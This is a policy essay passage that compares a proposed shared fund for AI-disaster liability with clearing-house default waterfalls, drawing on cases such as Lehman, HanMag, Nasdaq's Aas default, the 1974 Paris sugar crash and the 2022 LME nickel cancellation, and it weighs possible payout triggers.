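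A clearing house usually knows the size of its loss within days, but after an AI disaster, courts might take years to decide who was responsible and how much they owed. By then, some developers might have left the fund and others might have joined. Good rules could deal with most of the problems caused by this delay. They could require the developers who were members on the day of the harm to share the loss, even if they left later. The operator would also have to hold some money back, because paying the first claimants in full might leave too little for people who discovered their losses later.

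One advantage of the delay would be that AI developers could pay their assessments over several years, whereas a clearing house may need payment within days. The longer period would make it less likely that one disaster bankrupted all the developers.

Clearing houses face some slow legal claims of their own, for example after a fraud or a computer failure. The FSB guidance warns that such losses can take years to appear in full. Elliott notes that the full waterfall is generally not available for these losses, and that the clearing house has to rely on its own capital. Some clearing houses have insurance or arrangements for passing part of the loss to members. The comparison is imperfect because these losses are the clearing house's own, not a member's. Even so, the waterfall's good record with trading losses is only weak evidence that it would handle a mass of lawsuits well.

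AI developers would also be paying strangers, whereas members of a clearing house protect one another and, Elliott suggests, might even volunteer extra money to keep it running. Developers would save money whenever the fund rejected a claim, so they would have a reason to argue that the damage was smaller or that A's model had not caused it. To solve this problem, an independent administrator could decide the claims, and victims could claim from the fund directly, as in Afroze's plan, though developers would probably dislike giving up that much control.

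An AI fund has no substitute for a clearing house's recovery tools. A clearing house can cover almost any trading loss by holding back gains that it owes to its own members. But if an attack using A's model shuts down a power grid for a week, hospitals and factories lose money, and nobody gains the same amount. B might win some of A's customers, but its extra profit would not match the damage and would not be in the fund's hands. The fund can therefore pay out only what someone has paid in or promised.

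Cancelling contracts would not help either. It protects a clearing house by ending its promise to pay future gains, but victims of an AI disaster would be claiming for harm they had already suffered, so cancelling their claims would leave them with the loss. The fund could still use most resolution tools, such as special insurance, bonds that lose their value after a disaster, and extra calls on developers. But each would have a limit, and victims would bear any damage beyond those limits unless a government paid.

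## Clearing-house defaults that the layers absorbed

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed with $9 trillion of contracts at a London clearing house, and the other members lost nothing. Ten years later, one Norwegian electricity trader's default cost the members of a Swedish clearing house €107m. The outcomes differed mostly because Lehman had posted more than enough collateral to cover its losses, while the trader had posted far too little. In a Korean case from 2013, the defaulter had posted almost no collateral against the trades that ruined it.

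### Lehman Brothers, 2008

Lehman had a large portfolio of interest-rate swaps at SwapClear, a service of the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet. In these contracts one side pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum, and the other pays a rate that follows the market. If the sum is $100m, the fixed rate is 4% and the market rate falls to 3%, the side paying the fixed rate loses $1m a year. The $100m, called the notional value, never changes hands. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) lists 66,390 trades in five currencies. The $9 trillion was their total notional value, so the clearing house could have lost only a small fraction of it.

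LCH.Clearnet declared Lehman in default at 9.15 on the morning of Monday, September 15, according to Financial News, and six traders from other member banks had begun hedging the portfolio by 9.40. The banks took turns keeping experienced staff ready for this job. The traders had to keep what they saw confidential, since anyone who knew what the clearing house needed to buy or sell could have traded against it.

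The traders hedged the portfolio by adding swaps that would gain when Lehman's lost. For example, if Lehman's dollar swaps would lose money when interest rates fell, the traders added swaps that would profit from the fall. They reviewed the position every day and adjusted it as markets moved. Between September 24 and October 3, LCH.Clearnet auctioned the five hedged portfolios, one for each currency, to the other SwapClear members. A hedged portfolio is easier to sell because the buyer takes on little risk from the next day's price changes and so needs less of a discount.

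All this used about a third of the margin Lehman had posted, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The loss would have had to be about three times as large to reach even Lehman's own contribution to the default fund. Lehman also had portfolios at other clearing houses around the world, and all but one closed or transferred them within weeks without using up the collateral.

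Governments concluded that more trades should go through clearing houses. EMIR, the 2012 EU law that sets the order of the layers, also required clearing for many derivatives that banks had traded directly with each other.

Lehman's default is good evidence for margin and auctions but hardly any for shared funds, because no loss reached the shared fund. BIS attributes the result partly to Lehman's portfolio, which was fairly balanced and belonged to an even larger market. SwapClear alone cleared about half of the world's swaps between banks, so there were many possible buyers, whereas an AI fund would have no such market.

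Lehman failed because of losses outside its swaps business, so its collateral only had to cover losses on the swaps from interest-rate moves over the next few weeks. But a developer that failed after an AI disaster would probably fail because of the same harm its collateral was supposed to pay for.

The standby team is the part of the Lehman operation that AI developers could copy most easily. They could agree in advance to lend engineers to a competitor whose model was causing damage, under similar confidentiality rules, and rehearse the process every year. This might reduce the damage, though it wouldn't compensate anybody for it.

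### HanMag Securities, 2013

HanMag was a small Korean broker with a market value of about $20m, according to *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*. On December 12, 2013, it lost about 46.2bn won, or roughly $45m, through a typing mistake. According to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, an employee made the mistake while setting up the firm's automated trading software before the market opened. One setting, used to calculate interest, should have been the number of days remaining divided by 365, but the employee divided by 0.

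HanMag's software had no limits on the prices it could offer. That morning, it offered to sell one option on the Korean share index for 0.51 points when the option was selling for 32.5. It also offered to buy the same option for 62.65 points when it was available for 34.55.

Very little money was available to cover HanMag's loss before the other members' contributions were used. Finadium's *The Korea Exchange* points out that the exchange, which ran its own clearing house, did not require margin on a firm's own trades until the next day, and HanMag failed on the day it made the trades. HanMag asked the exchange to withhold the payments because the trades were a mistake, but the exchange paid the firms on the other side from its default fund the next day. It later claimed 41.1bn won from HanMag's estate, the amount it had paid minus HanMag's own contribution to the fund. The other members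 had therefore covered nearly nine tenths of the loss.

The exchange lost nothing at that stage. It had about 405bn won in capital and reserves, almost ten times what it took from the members, but its rules required it to use the members' money first. The figure comes from ISDA's *Review of clearing house risk management procedures* (2014), a letter to the exchange. ISDA is a trade association with more than 800 member institutions, many of them banks that pay into clearing-house funds.

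The members had to top up their contributions, which *Korea trading error prompts global clearing house review* described as a first in recent history. In its letter, ISDA asked the exchange to use some of its own capital before the members' money, automatically reject any trade a member could not afford, and state a limit on what each member could lose. Under the existing rules, a member could not leave without the approval of the exchange's board. ISDA's members had an interest in somebody else paying first, but their complaint about the missing limit was reasonable regardless, because a bank cannot set money aside for a debt of unknown size.

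The exchange dealt with the software problem first. It planned a "kill switch" for February 2014, which Euro2day described as a way to cancel erroneous orders from registered automated accounts and block new ones at the member's request. Changing the order of the layers took longer because it required amending Korean law, and FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association, still listed it as unfinished in June 2015. Korea Exchange now uses part of its own reserve before the other members' contributions. By 2022 the default fund had also grown to about 2.36 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily, or about fifty times HanMag's loss.

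The lawsuits lasted nine years. Most of the firms that had profited from the mistake returned the money to HanMag, but the hedge fund Casia Capital, which had gained about 36bn won, did not. Korea's deposit insurer, acting as HanMag's bankruptcy trustee, sued Casia for 10bn won of this and lost. The Supreme Court ruled in April 2023 that HanMag's carelessness barred it from cancelling the trades unless Casia had known about the mistake and exploited it, which the trustee had not proved. The exchange's claim for the 41.1bn won succeeded on the same day, but the exchange could recover only from what was left in HanMag's estate. BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reported that the dispute had also delayed the bankruptcy.

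HanMag resembles an AI disaster more closely than Lehman does. Badly configured software did the damage within minutes, and the loss was more than twice what the whole firm was worth, so the firm's size was a poor guide to the risk it posed. The timing of the margin is also a warning for an AI fund. If the fund reviewed each developer's collateral once a month and a developer released a much more capable model the day after a review, the collateral would match the old model for the next month. To avoid this, the operator would have to collect the extra collateral before the release.

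The firms on the other side of HanMag's trades had their money within a day, while the courts took nine years to settle who should bear the cost. That supports Afroze's idea of paying victims first and recovering the money afterwards. The exchange could pay quickly because its own records showed whom it owed and how much. An AI fund could perhaps pay as quickly for losses that are easy to document, such as a hospital's repair bills, and leave the harder claims for later.

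The Korean dispute over whose money should be used first would matter less financially for an AI fund, unless the operator's stake was large. The Korean exchange had enough money to cover HanMag's whole loss, but in the earlier example of a $25bn AI disaster, the operator's $0.5bn would spare the other developers only 2% of the damage.

### The price assumption that failed at Nasdaq

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, was the only individual among the members of the commodities service at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. In an example with invented prices, a trader making this kind of bet might buy Nordic power at €30 per megawatt-hour and sell German power at €45. If both prices rise by €5, the gain on one contract cancels the loss on the other. If the Nordic price falls by €2 while the German price rises by €3,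 the trader loses a total of €5 per megawatt-hour on the two contracts.

On September 10, 2018, changes in the weather forecast and in German carbon policy pushed the two prices apart. The gap widened by €5.56 in a day, according to *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), a set of answers from Nasdaq to its members. Nasdaq had set the margin for this position to cover a change of about €4. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and 99% had been under €1. Nasdaq (2018) called the move a "Black Swan", 17 times the normal daily change.

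BIS put less of the blame on bad luck. Nasdaq designed its basic margin to cover 99.2% of the previous year's two-day price moves, and added a quarter of the largest move. But it then gave Aas a 50% discount because Nordic and German prices usually moved together. If each contract needed €100 of margin on its own, he had to post €100 for the pair instead of €200. The discount was largest for the kind of position that would lose most if the prices stopped moving together.

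Nasdaq also charged no extra margin for the size of the position, even though the position made up a large part of a market that had been shrinking for a decade. It is unclear why. BIS mentions the suggestion that clearing houses may keep margins low to compete for business.

There was some warning, as the gap had widened on each of the five previous trading days, by €2.65 in total. Aas had met every margin call that week, but on the Monday he could not pay in full.

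### The auction and the refilled fund

Nasdaq declared Aas in default at 8.20 on Tuesday morning and sold the position in a closed auction, inviting four of its 166 members to bid. Nasdaq said it had looked for members that could take a large part of the position, and had wanted to avoid alarming the market and having to sell at even worse prices. That danger is real, and LCH.Clearnet had also kept Lehman's portfolio confidential. But LCH.Clearnet hedged for more than a week before its first auction, while Nasdaq sold within 48 hours. *The aftershocks of Einar Aas* reported criticism that the few bidders may have bought at a deep discount. Nasdaq published neither the size of the position nor the winning bid, so outsiders could not tell how much of the loss came from the price move and how much from the sale.

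The loss was €114m more than Aas's collateral and contribution could cover. It fell on the remaining layers as follows.

| Layer | Money available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's collateral and contribution | Not published | All |
| Nasdaq's first stake | €7m | €7m |
| Other members' commodities fund | €166m | €107m |
| Nasdaq's second stake, shared with its other services | SEK 200m (about €19m) | €0 |
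| Members' fund covering all services | Not published | €0 |
| Further guarantees from members | Not published | €0 |

According to Nasdaq, the EU formula for the operator's stake required only SEK 129m for the whole clearing house. Nasdaq had set aside SEK 145m and assigned SEK 70m of it (the €7m in the table) to commodities. The SEK 70m covered 6% of the loss.

The members then had to refill the fund to stay in the market. On Thursday, September 13, Nasdaq asked each of them to replace about 68% of its earlier contribution by the following Monday, and all of them did. Sweetcrude Reports put the share of the Finnish power company Fortum at about €20m and that of Norway's Statkraft at €5m. Some of the members were town councils and council-owned companies that had probably not thought of themselves as insuring a power trader.

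The price move also hurt other members, but none of them defaulted. *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports 49 margin breaches as of the end of September, cases in which a member's losses exceeded the margin it had posted.

Nasdaq raised its margins, particularly on bets on the gap between two prices, so that more of the risk would stay with the member that took it. It replaced its €7m and temporarily added another SEK 200m (about €19m) of its own money, to be used before the members' contributions. In December it kept this larger stake in place until further notice (Nasdaq 2018). It also hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to review how it managed risk.

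The members eventually got much of their money back. Aas agreed to sell his assets, and in its *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018) Nasdaq promised the proceeds to the members in proportion to their losses, with its own €7m to be repaid last. Nasdaq also paid the members about €20m and put their final losses at SEK 250–350m. That was about €24–33m at the exchange rate of the time, or between a fifth and a third of the original €107m.

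### The regulator's findings

More than two years later, the Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, reported serious faults in how Nasdaq chose and checked its members (*Warning and administrative fine*, 2021). Every member of a given category needed the same minimum capital, however large its positions. Nasdaq checked that capital once a year, using the member's latest annual report, which could already be out of date. A member could therefore pass the check and then build a position many times larger than it could afford.

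Finansinspektionen also found that Nasdaq had not actually sold Aas's contracts. The auction winner had instead agreed to a new set of contracts that mirrored them. This left Nasdaq holding both Aas's losing position and an opposite one, which it described as a perfect hedge because the two were supposed to cancel out. The regulator disagreed, because the two sets of contracts had different terms and paid out at different times, so some risk remained. Nasdaq held both until June 2019, although it had estimated that most contracts of this kind would take two to four days to close. In the meantime, Nasdaq had told members in press releases that the portfolio was "closed out".

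Finally, a currency mistake from 2015 had distorted some margin calculations. On one day in November 2018, Nasdaq collected about €50m too little from its commodities members. Some news reports linked this to Aas's default, but Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had neither examined nor established such a connection.

The regulator gave Nasdaq a warning and fined it SEK 300m. A court reduced the fine to SEK 250m in November 2022, and Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2023, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. Even the reduced fine was more than three times the SEK 70m Nasdaq had lost from its stake. The threat of fines may give an operator more reason to be careful than a small stake does, if a regulator can inspect its books. An AI fund's operator would need the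 same kind of supervision, because developers could hardly check for themselves whether it was measuring their competitors' risks properly.

### How one small member could drain an AI fund

The default at Nasdaq is much better evidence for a shared fund than Lehman's default. The members' money was available when the clearing house needed it, and they replaced it within days even though the same price move had hurt some of them.

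It is less reassuring that a single trader, Aas, could use up about two thirds of the fund when his portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the margin that Nasdaq held for commodities. In the example of the five AI developers, E is the smallest contributor, with $2bn of the $20bn default fund. Suppose one of E's models causes $19.5bn of damage. E's collateral and contribution pay the first $7bn, and the operator pays $0.5bn. A, B, C and D cover the remaining $12bn, which is also two thirds of the $18bn they paid in.

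The operator could make this less likely by basing E's collateral on the damage its models could do and refusing discounts that depend on shaky assumptions. E might ask for a discount because it has two safeguards, such as training that makes its model refuse dangerous requests and a separate filter that blocks them. If each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000. But if the same trick defeats both, they will fail together once in 100, and an operator that assumed the failures were unrelated will have underestimated the risk a hundredfold. Nasdaq made a similar mistake even though it had years of daily prices. The operator of an AI fund would know much less about how safeguards fail, so it should probably start with no discount and let developers earn one through testing.

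### Small losses among many members

The losses at Nasdaq and the Korea Exchange were small compared with what the members could afford. Nasdaq's 166 members would each pay about €0.6m if they split €107m equally. Nasdaq's parent group could have paid the entire €114m, about $130m, with roughly 3% of its 2019 revenue of $4.26bn. In the $25bn AI example, the four surviving developers pay an average of about $3.4bn each. They might well be able to pay, but Fortum finding €20m over a weekend is weak evidence that they could.

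None of the three clearing houses had to use the later steps of the waterfall either, such as cutting members' gains or cancelling their contracts. These cases make the layers look more reliable than they are, because the clearing house survived in all of them. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three clearing houses that did fail in the previous 50 years, all after weeks of unusually volatile prices and margin calls that their members could not pay.

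## Clearing houses that ran out of money or changed the rules

The clearing houses that failed were in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. None had a default fund that its members had paid into, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021). Once a defaulter's collateral ran out, there was little left to absorb the loss. These cases are therefore poor evidence that shared funds fail, though they do help show what happens without one.

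Three failures in 50 years are also too few to estimate a failure rate. All of them happened before 1988, and the total depends on what counts as a failure. BIS lists several near-failures, including that of a Brazilian clearing house in 1999 after two members defaulted. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange cancelled a morning's trades to prevent a wave of defaults. Its clearing house survived, so a count of failures would leave the episode out.

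### Paris, 1974

The Caisse de Liquidation cleared every trade on the Paris Commodity Exchange, mostly contracts to buy or sell sugar at a fixed price on a later date. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) reconstructs its collapse from French archives. The price of sugar rose from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a ton in the year to November 1974, and private investors rushed to buy. About 600 of them used the same broker, Nataf, whose share of all open contracts grew from 9% in January to 56% by early December.

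The clearing house charged every member the same margin, about 10% of a contract's value. Its rules allowed it to charge a large or risky broker more, but it never did. Archival records show that margins rose roughly in line with the sugar price, although the OTC Space's *History of Central Counterparty Failures and Near-Failures, Derivative Primer 7* blames the clearing house for not raising them as the market became more volatile. The London clearing house required only 2% and survived the same fall in prices. The difference was that private investors did little of the trading in London, while diversified financial firms did much more.

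The clearing house's shareholders seem to have noticed the danger. After margin increases, its shares rose by an average of 2.3% more than expected from the wider market's movements. Higher margins discourage trading and so reduce a clearing house's fees, which suggests that investors welcomed the increases because they thought the clearing house might fail. But Bignon and Vuillemey had only eight increases to study.

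Between November 21 and December 2, the price of sugar fell by 21%. The exchange capped daily falls at 300 francs, and the price hit that limit seven times, so many investors could not sell. Some stopped paying their margin calls. Nataf's own account went into deficit on November 25, but the clearing house waited a week to declare a default and kept registering Nataf's trades in the meantime. By then Nataf owed more than all the initial margin it had posted.

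The clearing house had 31.8m francs of its own capital. At the last market price of 6,217 francs, it would have lost about 8m. But Nataf's contracts covered roughly 100,000 tons, so each further fall of 100 francs would have cost another 10m. At a price below about 5,900 francs, the clearing house would have lost all its capital.

Bignon and Vuillemey think the clearing house delayed because its owners could not lose more than they had invested. Suppose a clearing house with 30m francs of capital can close a failing member's contracts today at a loss of 20m. If it waits, it is equally likely to lose nothing, because the price recovers, or to lose 100m.

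| Choice | Total loss | Owners pay | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20m | 20m | 0 |
| Wait, and the price recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and the price keeps falling | 100m | 30m | 70m |

Waiting costs the owners 15m on average, less than the 20m they would lose by acting. But it raises the average total loss to 50m.

The clearing house then tried to change the settlement price. With the support of brokers who had bet on rising prices, it persuaded the minister of commerce to close the market on December 3. Under a rule meant for wars and similar emergencies, every contract would then have been settled at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, about 7,400 francs. At that price Nataf would not have been in default. Sugar traders on the winning side offered to take over Nataf's contracts at 6,217 francs, which would have cost the clearing house about a quarter of its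 capital. It refused, and later turned down an offer of 5,700 francs too, even when the market price was far lower.

France's highest administrative court overturned the closure in June 1975, and the government appointed an administrator to find a settlement. The sellers accepted a price of 6,017 francs a ton, although sugar had by then dropped to about 1,500. A seller who had agreed to deliver at 7,000 francs therefore gained 983 francs a ton, instead of the 5,500 he would have gained at the new market price. Associations of sugar and beet producers added 15m francs, and the large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each. The state paid nothing directly. The market reopened in January 1976 with a new clearing house.

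### Kuala Lumpur, 1984

The Malaysian failure happened in March 1984, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which used newspaper reports from the time. BIS dates it to 1983. The price of palm oil rose by 275% between July and mid-January. A trader named Loo Cheng Ghee then sold large amounts for later delivery through the broker Sakapp Commodities. On February 22 the clearing house asked Sakapp to restrict its trading, so Loo spread his trades among five other brokers.

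Loo did not have the palm oil to deliver in March, so he had to buy contracts to cancel out those he had sold. His buying pushed the price up further and made his position worse. The exchange used its emergency powers on March 12, and all six brokers defaulted over the next two days.

Each broker had paid a deposit, but it covered only that broker's own trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia does not say how large the loss was or who finally bore it. Trading resumed after a week, but a year later volumes were down by more than 95%.

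Some people had raised concerns in January and February that Loo was manipulating the market. The board reportedly held back partly because some of its members had a financial stake in palm oil. A government inquiry later found that the main regulator had no powers and that its leaders believed the market regulated itself.

### Hong Kong, 1987

Hong Kong split the work of a clearing house among separate companies. The Futures Exchange ran the market, ICCH set the margins, and the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation paid if a member defaulted. ICCH was one of the guarantor's seven shareholders, but others would bear most of the guarantor's losses. The official inquiry, whose report the Securities and Futures Commission later reprinted in part, concluded that this structure confused responsibilities and obstructed proper risk management.

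The guarantor had HK$15m in capital and about HK$7.5m in reserves, roughly US$3m in total. It guaranteed trades in contracts on Hong Kong's main share index, a market where monthly turnover had grown almost twentyfold in 17 months. One trader, Robert Ng, and a few associates held more than half of the bets that shares would rise. The inquiry thought all three companies should have acted to contain such positions. The market commissioner had repeatedly asked for more resources, but the government often delayed or rejected the requests.

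On October 19, 1987, the share index fell 11%, while margins covered a fall of only about 8%. Members failed to pay HK$108m of the HK$382m they owed that day, a shortfall nearly five times the guarantor's entire funds. The stock and futures exchanges both closed for the rest of the week.

The chairman of the Futures Exchange wanted to cancel every contract at the last traded price. Brokers warned that this would make matters worse, because many investors on the winning side also owned shares and used the contracts as protection against a fall in share prices. Without that protection they would have had to sell HK$5–6bn of shares in a falling market. The government refused to cancel the contracts. It also refused at first to lend money, because it thought the guarantor's shareholders should pay.

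Over the weekend the government agreed to a HK$2bn loan to the guarantor and provided half of it. The guarantor's shareholders and a group of brokers and exchange members provided a quarter each. When the markets reopened on October 26, shares fell by another 33%, and the government and three banks arranged a second HK$2bn loan overnight. The guarantor didn't need the second loan, but it drew about HK$1.8bn of the first, roughly 80 times its own money.

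By June 1995 the lenders had received all their money back with interest, according to the Provisional Legislative Council's *Current status of the "Life Boat Loan"* (1997). The money came from the defaulters and from a special levy on trading at both exchanges, so people who had only bought shares helped pay for the futures market's losses. Cox, in *Central counterparties in crisis*, calls this the only known successful resolution of a clearing house. The inquiry recommended moving the clearing house into the exchange and creating a fund that clearing members would pay for.

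### Chicago, 1987

The same crash strained American clearing houses, but their problem was getting cash in time. BIS reports that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Options Clearing Corporation had difficulty collecting higher margins from their members. A firm can have enough assets to cover a margin call but not enough cash when it is due. Suppose a broker has lost $100m at one clearing house and gained $100m at another. If the first demands payment in the morning and the second pays out in the afternoon, the broker has to borrow $100m for a few hours.

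*Valuing the Futures Market Clearinghouse's Default Exposure During the 1987 Crash* reports rumours at the time that a major clearing house might fail. None did, which Bignon and Vuillemey attribute to interventions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI fund would usually have longer than a clearing house to collect money, but a hospital that has lost its computers may need help within days, so the fund would have to keep some of its money in cash or in assets it could sell immediately.

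### The London Metal Exchange, 2022

Nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) cost just under $30,000 a ton when trading opened on Monday, March 7, 2022. It closed that day at $48,078, according to a later appeal judgment (Males, 2024). Shortly after six the next morning it reached $101,365. Firms that had sold nickel for later delivery faced huge losses, and buying nickel to limit them would have pushed the price even higher.

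The LME's clearing house, LME Clear, had called for a record $3.5bn in margin on Friday and another $5.1bn on Monday morning. Several members paid late. At Tuesday's prices it would have had to call for about $19.75bn, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange*. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8.15 and later cancelled all nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12bn, so LME Clear did not have to base its margin calls on them.

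The LME said that at least seven clearing members could have defaulted, leading to a "death spiral" that endangered the wider market (Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023)). Two firms on the winning side of the trades sued. Elliott Associates, an American hedge fund that had sold nickel on Tuesday, put its lost profits at $456m, and the trading firm Jane Street put its own at $15m (The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*). They criticised the LME's chief executive for considering the harm that margin calls would do to some members.

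Their complaint had some merit. If members had defaulted, the losses would have gone through the waterfall, starting with the defaulters' own money. Cancelling the trades put part of the cost on people who had sold at the market price and had not defaulted.

The High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023. According to Mining Weekly's *LME triumphs in lawsuit over cancelled nickel trades*, the judges thought little could be more likely to make the market disorderly than the defaults the LME feared. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott Associates' appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025.

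British law protects exchanges from most damages claims over their regulatory work, but not from claims under human rights law (Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange*, 2024). Elliott Associates therefore argued that the LME had interfered with its property. The Court of Appeal accepted that the trades were property, but held that Elliott's rights had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel them (Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*). That power was already in the rulebook, though the cancellation felt like a change of rules to the traders.

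The exchange had still managed the crisis badly. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, fined the LME £9.2m, the first time it had fined an exchange of this type. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) covered the LME's controls up to the moment trading stopped, not the cancellation. The LME had automatic limits on price movements, but had taught staff to treat them mainly as protection against mistaken orders. When the limits blocked genuine orders on Tuesday morning, junior staff in Hong Kong widened them and then, at 4.49am London time, switched them off. The price rose from $60,000 to more than $100,000 in the next 80 minutes.

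Senior managers in London had known on Monday evening that a further price rise could cause several defaults, but they had not told the Hong Kong team to call them if it happened. A board member woke at about 5.30 and saw the prices. The LME also could not see very large private contracts outside the exchange, which contributed heavily to the rise. It has since required weekly reports on such positions.

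Developers in an AI fund might also want to change the terms when a large bill arrived, and hospitals and households would be far less able than Elliott Associates to afford the loss. The law would need to fix the fund's terms before a disaster and give someone other than the developers the power to suspend payments.

### The same weaknesses with five members

The Reserve Bank of Australia considers that modern rules have largely fixed the faults behind the three failures. Clearing houses now have default funds, larger charges for concentrated positions and stronger supervision. The Bank is probably right about most clearing houses, though the LME still came close to multiple defaults under the modern rules. An AI fund could copy these rules, but some would be less effective with only a handful of members.

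Concentration is the clearest example. Nataf held more than half of the Paris market's open contracts, and the clearing house could have stopped it from growing so large. In an AI fund with five members, every member is large from the start. Developer A provides 30% of the default fund, and a position limit could not make it a small member.

The operator would also have to look for risks that several members share. Loo avoided a restriction on one broker by moving to five others, and all six brokers defaulted together. If three developers relied on the same flawed safety filter, one method of defeating it could cause claims against all three, and separate reviews of each developer might miss this. A developer might also use a powerful model inside the company without releasing it, which would leave the operator with a gap in its information similar to the LME's. The fund's rules would need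 to require developers to report such models.

Delay would be harder to prevent in AI than in finance. The Paris clearing house could see every day that Nataf owed it money, and still waited a week. Suppose a test suggests that A's new model could help people attack power grids, and the operator considers demanding another $5bn of collateral. A would object immediately, while the harm might never happen. If the operator waited and was wrong, it could lose at most its $0.5bn stake. Agreeing in advance which test results trigger extra collateral would make it harder to delay. But the LME had automatic limits too, so the operator's staff should not be able to switch off the triggers without independent approval.

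Developers should not control the board that gives this approval. The president of the Paris clearing house was a former broker whose firm still had a small bet on rising sugar prices. The president of the brokers' association, which joined the clearing house in pushing for the closure, had a much larger one. On an AI fund's board, developer A would have a reason to resist higher collateral, while developer B might support it just to slow A down. Bignon and Vuillemey recommend giving more influence to firms that need the market to survive, such as the sugar producers who helped pay for the Paris settlement. For AI, hospitals and power companies might play that role. They might one day need to claim from the fund, so they would want it to have enough money whichever developer caused the harm.

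A long quiet period could also lead developers to put too little into the fund. In Paris the 10% margin covered the largest fall permitted in one day, but only if the clearing house could then sell the contracts. In Hong Kong the guarantor's money did not keep up with the market at all. If an AI fund paid only a few small claims in its first ten years, developers would probably argue that $20bn was excessive, even though those claims would be little evidence of what a catastrophe would cost.

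Governments intervened more often than they paid. The French state arranged a settlement at no direct cost, and Hong Kong got its loan back. Neither outcome would be easy to repeat for AI. In Paris the winners gave up part of their gains, but victims of an AI disaster would have none to give up. Hong Kong recovered its money from later trading, but an AI levy would work only if people kept buying AI services after the disaster. A $100bn loan repaid over eight years would cost the industry $12.5bn a year before interest.

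## Which harms would trigger the fund and who would have to join

A clearing house can easily tell when it needs its layers of funds, because a member misses a payment of a known size on a known day. An AI fund would have no such signal, so its rules would have to define another event that would release the money. They would also have to specify which developers must join, since a developer outside the fund will have paid nothing into it.

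### From harm to payment

Suppose attackers use an AI agent to shut down the computers at 50 hospitals. Before the fund pays, someone has to work out which model the agent ran on, whether the model's developer is legally responsible, and how much the damage cost.

Tracing the harm to a model may be the easiest step. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect it to be feasible in most cases, unlike with climate change. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more doubtful, because several companies in different countries often contribute to one product. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives false health information. The model is easy to identify, but whether the American developer owes anything is unsettled.

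Liability is harder, because there are few precedents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that it is unclear how careful developers have to be, and whether they or their users should pay when an agent causes harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new situations like this, but he still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

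The damage may take longest to measure. It might take years to establish which patients died because their treatment came too late.

### Four possible triggers

A court judgment is the safest trigger for the other developers, because a court will have heard the evidence before they have to pay. But it is very slow. HanMag's lawsuits took nine years, even though the facts were simple. Many cases settle before judgment, so the fund would have to cover settlements too, and a developer could abuse them. In the example of the five developers, A pays the first $11bn of any loss and its competitors pay nearly everything after that. Suppose a court would have awarded $25bn. If A has no other money the victims can reach, it could settle for $40bn just to end the case and still lose only $11bn, while the other four would lose $28.5bn instead of $13.5bn. The operator would therefore need the right to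 reject a settlement.

Under Friedman's basic plan, competitors pay once the responsible developer has run out of money. This insolvency trigger keeps the fund out of cases that the developer can afford. But a developer could go bankrupt because its customers left or its computing bills were too high, so the rules would have to require unpaid damages as well. That brings back much of the delay, because someone has to establish what the victims are owed. The owners could also move money out before the collapse. If a developer has $40bn and owes $100bn, moving $30bn to a sister company raises the shortfall from $60bn to $90bn.

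A third option is to release the money once the harm passes a fixed size. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which would apply after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1bn of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's draft federal bill starts at 50 deaths or $1bn of damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, but it covers when the government could stop a model rather than who pays.

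Financial losses are easier to dispute than deaths, which are usually quick to count. If losses are $950m and the threshold is $1bn, the victims have a reason to look for another $50m, and the developer has a reason to blame part of the damage on something else. A developer might also describe one long failure as several small ones. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses this by adding up the harm over any 12 months, so three $400m incidents in that period would count as $1.2bn. Lost sales might not count as property damage, although a large outage could still qualify as a disruption of infrastructure.

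A $1bn threshold would be low for a shared fund, but a false alarm at $1.2bn would use only A's own collateral and cost its competitors nothing.

An official declaration would be the fastest trigger, because a minister or agency could make one within days. But the decision would be exposed to political pressure of the kind that closed the Paris sugar market in 1974. A government could refuse to declare a disaster because it wanted to protect an AI company, or declare one too readily because it disliked the company. In the United States, the obvious agency to make the declaration is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI safety center. It is meant to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

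| Trigger | Speed | Risk of a false positive | Main way to manipulate it | Liability rule it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
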